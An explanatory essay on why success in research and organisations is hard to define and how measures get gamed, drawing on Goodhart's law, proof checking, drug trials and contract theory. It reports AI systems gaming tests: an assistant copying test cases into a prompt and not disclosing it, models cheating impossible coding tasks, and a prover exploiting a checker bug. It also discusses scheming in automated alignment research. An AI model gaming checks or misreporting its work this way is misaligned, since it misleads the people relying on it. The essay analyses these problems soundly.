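# Defining Success in Research and Organisational Work, and Measuring Progress Without Gaming

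## What a verifiable outcome is, and why measures fail as targets

A verifiable outcome is a result that a third party can check against a criterion fixed in advance, with reasonable effort and the same verdict each time. Examples are who won a chess game and whether a bridge carries a stated load. Much valuable work has no such outcome. Nobody can write down beforehand what a good decade of cancer research will find, or say on the day of a merger how to tell whether the merged organisation works better. Managers, funders and AI developers therefore judge such work by stand-in measures, such as papers published or tests passed. A stand-in measure can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to represent. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and it has become prominent again with the training of AI systems.

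### A small case and the basic terms

A developer was building a spam classifier by prompting a large language model to label messages "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). The prompt included a few labelled examples. Some test messages kept failing, so the developer asked an AI coding assistant to add examples of kinds the prompt did not yet cover. Many of the failing tests then passed, but the developer read the new prompt and found that this was because the assistant had copied the failing test messages and their correct answers into it. When the developer objected, the assistant did the same thing again in a less obvious way, and it wrote new examples only after several blunt corrections. Anyone who looked only at the number of passing tests would have thought the problem was solved.

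The developer then recreated the episode as an experiment, giving four models the prompt, a test set of twenty messages, the classifier's score of about 75%, and a request for roughly ten more diverse examples. In 20 runs per model, Qwen3-coder copied test messages into the prompt in 15, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, though Sonnet 5 wrote examples that closely followed the test messages' templates. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of its 11 cases and Qwen in none. When told of the overlap and asked for replacements, Qwen still copied test messages in four of its 15 cases and Gemini in one. The experiment covered only one task and eighty runs, and newer models have since replaced all four, so it shows that this copying happens in ordinary work but not how often.

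In this case, the developer is the *principal*, who sets the work and wants it to succeed. The assistant is the *agent*, the person, team or AI system that does the work. The *goal* is a classifier that sorts future mail correctly. The developer could not inspect future mail, so they relied on a *measure*, or proxy, which was the share of twenty messages that the classifier labels correctly. A *criterion* is the rule for judging results by the measure, and here the rule was that more passing tests meant a better prompt. The test set was a *visible measure* because the assistant could read it while working. A fresh batch of messages that the assistant never saw would have been a *held-out measure* of the same goal.

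With both kinds of measure in hand, a principal can put a number on the trouble. Write V for the score on the visible measure and H for the score on the held-out one, before (0) and after (1) the work:

gap = (V₁ − V₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

Suppose the visible score had risen from 75% to 95% and the score on fresh messages from 75% to 80%. Only 5 of the 20 points gained would have carried over to new messages, leaving a gap of 15 points. With twenty messages, each one moves the score by five points, so a small gap may be noise. The developer counted copies and never ran the fresh batch, so the real gap is unknown.

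*Gaming* means raising the measure without advancing the goal, with or without intent to deceive. The definition doesn't require intent because whoever relies on the measure is misled either way. Guidance on AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, whatever the model understood. When an AI system games a measure, in training or in use, it is usually called *reward hacking*.

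### Five conditions

An outcome is verifiable to the degree that it meets five conditions: the principal fixes the criterion before the work starts, a third party can apply it, repeating the check gives the same verdict, the check is practical to carry out, and the verdict comes soon enough to act on. Three tasks show how widely work varies on these conditions.

| Condition | Proof in a proof-checking language | Trial of a new drug | Reorganisation of a government department |
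|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion fixed in advance | Yes, to the last symbol | Yes, in the trial protocol | Seldom; aims are broad |
| Third party can apply it | Yes, with free software | Yes, a regulator | Auditors exist but have little to apply |
| Repeatable verdict | Very nearly always | Mostly; chance can produce a false success | No |
| Affordable check | Yes | Only where the stakes are high | Probably, if tracking starts early |
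| Short delay | Yes | Months to years | Years |

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof step by step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a strict procedure for when the agent might try to cheat. The principal writes a "challenge" file with the theorem and a blank for the proof, and the agent submits a solution. A tool called comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it relies on match exactly in the two files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept the proof. Once the principal has written the challenge, the procedure involves no human judgment.

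A drug trial has a fixed criterion too, since the protocol names the endpoint and the size of effect that will count. The third party is a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Repeatability is weaker, because a useless drug can do well by luck. At the conventional statistical threshold, a drug with no effect has a one in forty chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a one in 1,600 chance in two independent trials. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one-trial standard for new drug approvals* recounts that the FDA typically asked for two trials for this reason for more than half a century. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by agency leaders Prasad and Makary (2026), announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. That evidence may be a second trial, but it may also be animal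 studies or data on similar drugs, so how repeatable the verdicts remain will depend on how strong it is.

The remaining two conditions, cost and delay, help explain the pressure to drop the second trial. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* cites median estimates from $19 million to $200 million for a single late-stage trial, before counting failures. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found that the decisive trials behind accelerated approvals, most of them for cancer and blood diseases, lasted a median of ten months. The full period from the start of clinical trials to approval is much longer, with a median of 7.9 years in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*.

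The reorganised department does badly on almost every count. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted over 90 reorganisations of central government bodies between May 2005 and June 2009, at about £15 million each for those it could cost. Its report *Reorganising central government* (2010) found that no department had set metrics for the benefits that were supposed to justify the change. The Office was competent and independent, but it had no criterion to apply, and it concluded that nobody could demonstrate value for money. *Reorganising government*, a later summary by the Office, reports that the department formed by merging the Foreign Office with the Department for International Development had not systematically tracked the merger's benefits either. The nature of the work only partly explains this, since most of the smaller public bodies in the 2010 survey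 did set metrics.

A criterion can meet all five conditions and still miss the goal, because the conditions concern only the quality of the verdict. Behaving more like the mathematician might therefore not have been enough for the department. The spam tests, for example, met all five conditions. The developer had fixed them in advance, anyone could run them, they gave much the same answer each time, and they took little effort and finished within moments.

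Even Lean is open to this failure. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five widely used collections of Lean problems on which developers test AI provers. Its automated checks raised 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the collections. Many are warnings, and some repeat from version to version, but in 398 cases a machine could certify the defect, for instance by producing a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a statement that looks right can mean something different in Lean. Other faults are omissions. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version dropped the second part, so a prover can solve it with a correct proof of an easier theorem.

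In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei includes the missing requirement in his own list of five properties that make a task suitable for training AI. He wants agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, many checks at once, a score that ranks solutions by degree, and "low noise", meaning a tight correlation between the check and the solution's real quality. The spam tests lost that correlation, though they may well have had it when the developer wrote them.

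### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law concerns this kind of loss. In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so many set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart, in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property crash could explain some of this, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he was struck by how the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

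At a conference in Sydney that year he offered the rule that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a joke, based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. Looking back, though, he gives two reasons why it should hold. People under a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to report success, and may look away when they notice manipulation. The second reason deserves more attention than it gets, because it means that we cannot always rely on those authorities to police their own targets.

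Most people know Goodhart's law in a blunter form, which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. It says that a measure that people turn into a target "ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities, which *tends* to fail under pressure, whereas Strathern's measure simply stops being good. In her example, the more that universities expect every student to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without any cheating, and even if the students have learned more. Goodhart's version is more useful for choosing a measure because it allows that the link with the goal may weaken a little or a lot, and one can try to find out which.

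The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s from the evaluation of social programmes. He argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it will also be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, which resembles the spam classifier, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid the contractors according to the gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, then defended this by arguing that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test.

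Campbell illustrated the other half of the law with the police. Where a force was judged by the share of crimes it solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed. This made both the statistic and the sentence wrong. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It covers enough different institutions to make the pattern credible, but it cannot establish how strong the effect is or which indicators are unaffected. He thought some were, including the census.

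### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In AI research, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which helps identify the work that these laws threaten most. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies. Crisp tasks can still be slow and expensive to judge, as the drug trial shows, and some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule. The troublesome cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without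 good evidence, so a panel of the best experts of the time would have approved a bad theory.

Tasks with verifiable outcomes often depend on judgements that are harder to verify. Testing an AI model for bad behaviour produces a number, but someone must first decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous transcripts. Improving a spam classifier likewise requires deciding which unusual messages should count as spam.

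This matters more now because developers train and select AI systems on checkable outcomes at great scale. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Training can therefore reinforce a loophole that a human worker might never find, even if it turns up only occasionally. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which gives developers a strong reason to seek tasks with automatic checks. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that benchmarks also over-represent tasks that are easy to score, and so overestimate what models can do elsewhere. AI systems are already finding loopholes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on a bug that let a proof appear to succeed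 without the kernel's ordinary check. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Opus 4.7 model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks deliberately made impossible to pass honestly.

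## Why success in research is hard to define in advance

Unlike most coding tasks, research projects often start without a test, because nobody yet knows which result would count as success. A funder can still write down a criterion, such as "prove this conjecture" or "measure this effect", but researchers may find during the work that it was the wrong one.

### Changing questions, late pay-offs and useful failures

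In 1750 Leonhard Euler had a formula for solids with flat faces: V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. As *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) recounts, Euler assumed that a solid was a single piece with no holes or cavities. A picture frame has a hole through it and gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about another century of counterexamples and argument to work out which solids the formula covers, and some of the concepts they needed did not exist in Euler's day. If a patron had paid for a proof that the formula holds for every solid with flat faces, the project would have failed because that statement is false, even though the statement led to a better question than anyone could have asked in 1750.

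A patron could let researchers revise the question as they learn, but they may then redefine success as whatever they find. Drug trials fix their endpoint in a protocol to guard against this. A fixed criterion works best when people already know what an answer would look like, but Euler's contemporaries did not understand their question well enough to know that.

Even when the question doesn't change, an answer's value may depend on what other people later do with it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. One gave a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the new running time at roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999, compared with n log n for the method that had stood since the 1960s.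 For a signal with a million points, that formula implies a saving of less than one part in a trillion.

Aaronson does not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. He is sure, though, that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. He may well be right, but checking the algorithm cannot confirm a forecast about other people's future work. A funder who had to decide that week whether the result was worth having would have needed to rely on such a forecast.

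Research can also succeed without finding the effect it was looking for. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the luminiferous aether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles and compared them when they came back. If the Earth was moving through an aether, turning the apparatus should have put the halves out of step, but they found no shift of the expected size. The experiment failed to measure the Earth's speed through the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues credit it, together with Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, with forcing physicists to give the aether up. A null result is only informative if the experiment would probably have detected a real effect, since a faulty instrument would also have found nothing. Someone has to judge whether the experiment was good enough, and a criterion based only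 on whether an effect was found leaves out that judgement.

A failed proof can be useful in a similar way. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes his attempt to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A journal reviewer found no error in the sixty-page paper but thought it very unlikely to be right, and advised him to rewrite the proof in Lean. Fukui, a psychiatrist who had never used Lean, did so with the help of AI coding agents. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from one remaining claim, and when he had to write that claim out, he saw that his paper had never proved it. He had not solved the problem, but the next person to work on it can start from that claim.

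### Indirect measurement and shared assumptions

It can also be hard to get good evidence that a project has succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine this problem in AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research, and each generation of agents helps judge whether the next is safe to deploy. The final product would be an overall safety assessment, given as the probability that the next system is not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

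One reason is that researchers cannot directly observe whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm, because they cannot safely give it the chance and wait to see. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how well good results on these predict the behaviour of a stronger system in real use. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when it uses surrogate outcomes, which are early results that stand in for later ones, because the later results eventually arrive.

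Someone must also combine the findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would be far more convincing than one, but these ten may all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails, even though each paper is correct given its assumptions.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and that each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds that the system is not scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose instead that all ten depend on one theory, that after reading them we still give the theory a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers tell us nothing. The chance of scheming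 is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

which is about fifty times higher. Ten more papers of the same kind would bring the first estimate down to about one in a million. The other would stay near 5% for as long as the doubt about the theory remained, so at that point a single study that tested the theory would be worth more than the ten papers.

In practice, nobody has a list of the assumptions that a body of research shares. AI agents may have the same training, and reviewers may have the same biases. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers and ignore the rest would make the assessment depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

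Even automated checks can share flaws. DeMillo and Lipton report that the proof checker Lean accepted some invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. Nanoda, an independently written checker, missed the errors too because it had some of the same flaws, so the agreement between the two programs was weaker evidence than it looked.

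### Errors that reviewers miss

Developers often train AI models on human feedback, which reinforces whatever reviewers approve of. This improves the work when reviewers can recognise good work. But Bowkis and colleagues describe some fuzzy tasks as "hard-to-supervise" because human judgement on them is systematically wrong. On these tasks, reviewers will approve of some errors, and training will reinforce those too.

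If a batch of research has twenty errors and reviewers would notice fifteen, training on their feedback might remove those fifteen and leave the five they cannot see. The research would be better, but reviewers would find nothing wrong with it and could easily conclude that no errors remain. Training might also add hidden errors if they make a result look more convincing. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI research that has passed human review could end up with more errors than comparable human research, though they do not measure this.

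Human researchers also write for the approval of referees and grant committees, so the difference is one of degree. But AI mistakes may also be harder to spot because they do not resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer used to human colleagues might never think to check the file names. The volume of AI research makes mistakes even harder to spot, since reviewers under pressure to read more will read less carefully. Once agents design their own measures, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that optimises for it.

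### Where trying again corrects errors

Much of this argument applies to all science. Economists and psychologists also infer what they care about from proxies, share assumptions with their colleagues and want to please referees. Science has made progress anyway because, according to Bowkis and colleagues, later work often exposes earlier mistakes. They think this iteration works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to confirm or reject with much confidence.

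Alignment differs from other fields, on their account, because the crucial mistake may be impossible to correct. If an assessment wrongly clears a dangerous system, people may discover the error only through the catastrophe it causes. The conclusion that agents must make these judgements well the first time depends on this step. Without it, the argument supports only the conclusion that progress will be slow and unreliable, as it is in several other fields.

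This step is convincing for the decision to deploy a very capable system, but less so for the research that comes before. Researchers can test a lie detector as often as they like on a small model they have trained to lie. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning. They doubt that methods that work on these models will work on systems more capable than people. If the methods do work on those systems, alignment is more like other sciences than the argument suggests.

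The same test can help a principal in any field decide how much effort to put into a criterion. If a mistake will show up soon and do little damage, a rough criterion that people can revise is good enough. If a mistake could stay hidden for years or cause irreversible harm, more of the thinking has to happen before the work starts. Much research falls between these two cases. Later trials can correct a mistaken drug study, but too late for some of the patients who took the drug.

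### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics is the best place to find out whether perfect checking would remove these problems, because machines can now check even very long proofs. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the classic problem of number theory. He had found the proof while working with Anthropic's Claude. The release was a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper setting out the argument.

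A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, which guards against the shared blind spots that DeMillo and Lipton describe.

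Fukui divides the work of a mathematics referee into five questions, and the Riemann proof shows how differently they can turn out.

| Question for a referee | The Riemann proof in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the argument correct? | Yes; machines checked it within a day |
| Does it prove what it claims to? | Yes; experts had vetted the statement earlier, and tools confirmed the match |
| Does the result matter? | Yes, but everyone knew this before the proof |
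| Can other mathematicians understand and use it? | Not yet |
| Who deserves the credit? | Unclear; Alpöge says that Claude proposed a decisive step |

Even deciding what the proof shows required human judgement, though most of it came years earlier. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no true value at the point 1, but Lean's conventions assign it a value there. According to Fukui, two mathematicians noticed that an early version of the Lean statement depended on this arbitrary value. If the value had been zero, the hypothesis as written would have been trivially false. Others showed that it is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point altogether.

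Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could understand why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every machine check he ran on the proof finished without errors. The 22 November version of his 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Many mathematicians care more about why a theorem is true than about whether it is true. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians usually want understanding, and that a collection of answers does not satisfy them. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) makes the point with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. A valid but opaque machine proof in 1990 would have shown that the theorem was true, but mathematicians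 would still have lacked the ideas that make the eventual proof important.

DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that a proof is effectively useless if a graduate student can learn nothing from it. This seems too strong. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and a checked proof removes that condition even if nobody understands the proof. They reply that such theorems were valid all along. That is true, but until November nobody knew whether their conclusions held. With a checked proof, researchers also know that they will not waste years trying to explain something false.

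The importance of most theorems, unlike that of the Riemann Hypothesis, is open to question. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, notes that mathematicians could once mostly avoid this question because proving a difficult theorem also settled its significance, "if far from perfectly". Difficulty was a reasonable measure of worth, since few people would spend years on a problem that nobody cared about. Now that machines can prove hard theorems with little effort, difficulty is a much less useful measure, even though nobody gamed it. Braverman concludes that mathematicians must decide openly what counts as good research. They are the best-informed judges available, but they also have careers to protect, so Goodhart's worry about authorities who assess their own success applies to them too.

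### How one conference responded

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned some of these concerns into rules. *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says STOC adopted them because AI now makes it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers fear a flood of submissions, more of them mediocre, and talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

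For STOC 2027, each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and the call for papers requires every author to be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject it for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. The conference could therefore turn down a correct proof of an important theorem because its authors cannot explain it.

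STOC drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without the new rules. The public list shows 1,665. The limits did not keep submissions near their old level, although the total might have been higher without them. Other conferences have grown too. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

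The video is itself a proxy for understanding, since authors can rehearse a talk and viewers cannot question a recording. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a stricter approach that a group of theory faculty proposed for hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them, for instance in a talk at a blackboard. This is closer to a held-out measure because a live audience can ask about something the speaker has not prepared. Fortnow also expects that once committees judge candidates by their disclosures of AI use, candidates will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. A saying he quotes, "Deans can't read but they can count," reflects a habit of counting papers that is older than AI.

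### Whether hard-to-check tasks lag behind

How easily work can be checked is a matter of degree. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which Wei calls "asymmetry of verification". A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. A team may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any user can soon tell whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, a scientific hypothesis may take a minute to propose and years to test.

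Preparation can make work easier to check. A hard mathematics problem is quick to mark once someone supplies the answer, and code is quick to check once someone writes good tests. The Riemann proof could be checked in a day because people had already spent years writing definitions and building checkers. A task may therefore look unverifiable because nobody has yet done this preparation.

Todd (2026) broadens this argument in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. He points out that AI can be worse at a task and still improve at it. In his view, AI is a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, but is catching up fast. The usual training methods still work on such tasks, though they take longer, and skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

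Todd supports this with a wide range of evidence. One benchmark, LMCA, has models rate over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compares their ratings with experts' ratings. The models have improved steadily, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete any tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark is meant to measure "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments. Models design experiments to optimise some outcome, and score better if they reach the same result with less computing power. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but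 he thinks they are probably still improving fast.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI is getting better only at mathematics and coding, but weaker evidence about the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. LMCA scores models on their agreement with experts, so a model that shared the experts' mistakes would do well on it. The research-taste benchmark tests how well a model designs experiments after someone else has decided what to optimise, and that decision is a large part of taste. The legal results show progress on work that used to depend on expert judgement, but they do not show where the skill came from. It may not have carried over from checkable work, because developers can train directly on many fuzzy tasks that people judge well. Bowkis and colleagues explain AI's success at writing this way.

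All such evidence also leaves out the tasks that are hardest to score, because showing that AI is improving at a task requires a way to score it. For the same reason, it is difficult to show that AI lags on those tasks.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the difficulty. It fitted several growth curves to earlier results on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed clear acceleration: a general capability index, the length of task that models can complete in half of their attempts, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best explanation was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

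These three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check tasks "may not have seen the same speedup". The study did not measure progress on such tasks, so it cannot show that they lag. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but this is not evidence about harder-to-check tasks, because WeirdML consists of machine learning problems that a computer scores automatically. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The study could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. But if Epoch AI's suggestion is right, progress on a task does not speed up just because the task is easy to check; developers also have to train for it.

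Both views could be right, because Todd mainly asks how soon AI will do this work well, while Bowkis and colleagues ask how anyone would know. Models could quickly become better at research judgement while the people who rely on them still cannot identify the cases where the models are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research projects whose results came out after the models' training data ends. Later work has already shown which judgements in those projects were right, so testers can check the agents' judgements against results the agents have not seen. If models trained mainly on checkable tasks did well, this would support Todd's view that skill carries over, at least to projects that reached a clear result.

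## Why success in organisational work is hard to define in advance

Researchers often cannot say what a good result will look like, but people who run organisations usually have a better idea. A head teacher can often tell which teachers are good, and a prison governor can often tell which guards stay calm in a fight, but neither could easily write a rule that would let a stranger reach the same verdict. Economists call an outcome *observable* if the people in a deal can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to a court or another outsider. A court can enforce payment only for something verifiable, so contracts leave out much of what the parties care about.

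### Incomplete contracts

The economist Oliver Hart explains the problem in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), with the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can list in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem is ash. High-ash coal costs the mine less to produce and the plant more to burn, and the contract allows it. Both sides can now see what the contract should have required, but the mine can still charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant would have to pay a lot to bring coal from elsewhere.

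In the 1980s Hart and Sanford Grossman, and later John Moore, asked who decides matters that a contract leaves out, and answered that the asset's owner does. If the plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, needs permission to try a new idea and may have to share the gains, which gives the manager less reason to look for one. A principal who cannot write a full criterion can therefore keep the right to decide later, but the people doing the work may then show less initiative.

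Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to this theory in 1999, when they showed that a contract could make the parties reveal what they both know. Suppose the mine and the plant both know what the coal costs to produce, but no court does. The mine states a cost, and the plant can challenge it with a lower figure. If the plant challenges, the mine pays a large fine and must choose whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. A mine that had exaggerated would profit by supplying, which would show that it had lied, and the plant would receive the fine. An honest mine would refuse, and the plant would pay a fine for a false challenge. Both sides do best by being honest, so the cost becomes verifiable.

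Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that works this way, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the idea. He concludes that people are not fully rational. That conclusion is awkward for an economic theorist, but a principal can easily accept that the contracts people actually sign have gaps, even if complete ones are possible in theory.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, examined what American contracts with private prisons left unspecified. These prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner than public ones, mainly because they spent less on staff. A government can easily write the price into a contract, usually as a daily rate per prisoner, along with some aspects of quality. Contracts could adopt the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons, and those on food covered the number of meals, the calories and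 the time between meals. The standard on physical force was much vaguer, allowing it for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, and "only as a last resort". The standards required 120 hours of training for new guards, but included little else about the quality of the training or the guards.

Hart and colleagues built a model around this difference. A prison manager can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or into raising quality. The government can see both effects but cannot prove either in court. A private contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm. To use made-up numbers, suppose a contractor puts in $300,000 of effort to save $1 million on guards, and the change does $900,000 of harm to safety. The contractor gains $700,000, while society loses $200,000. A public manager would need the government's approval and would get only part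 of the $100,000 left after the harm, which is too little to justify the $300,000 of effort. But the public manager also has less reason to look for real improvements.

The choice between public and private provision therefore depends on how much harm unseen cost-cutting can do. Hart and colleagues favour private rubbish collection, where careless staff do little damage, and public maximum-security prisons, where they can do a lot. They also favour private weapons suppliers, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform.

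Their evidence on prisons is thin, as they admit. In Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two public prisons. The state's evaluation nevertheless rated all three highly and put little weight on the injuries because the prisons may have reported them differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified the types of worker to hire but still let the company take on former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. However, the company had also broken the contract's rules on training, and the immigration service had not enforced them, a problem that a more complete contract would not have solved.

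### Several tasks and one bonus

Incentives can also do damage when the contract works exactly as written. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not cover.

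In their main model, an agent divides time between several tasks, all equally tiring per hour. The principal benefits from every task but can measure only some of them. On a fixed wage, the agent will happily work a certain number of hours and does not mind how to divide them, so follows the principal's wishes. If the principal adds a bonus for one of the measured tasks, the agent moves every hour to that task, because only time spent there earns extra money. The bonus may also persuade the agent to work longer, but the extra hours go to the same task.

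Suppose the value of the work is the hours spent on task one multiplied by the hours spent on task two, so both tasks are essential. The principal can measure only task one.

| Arrangement | Hours on task one | Hours on task two | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Bonus on task one; all hours move | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus on task one; three hours stay on task two | 9 | 3 | 27 |

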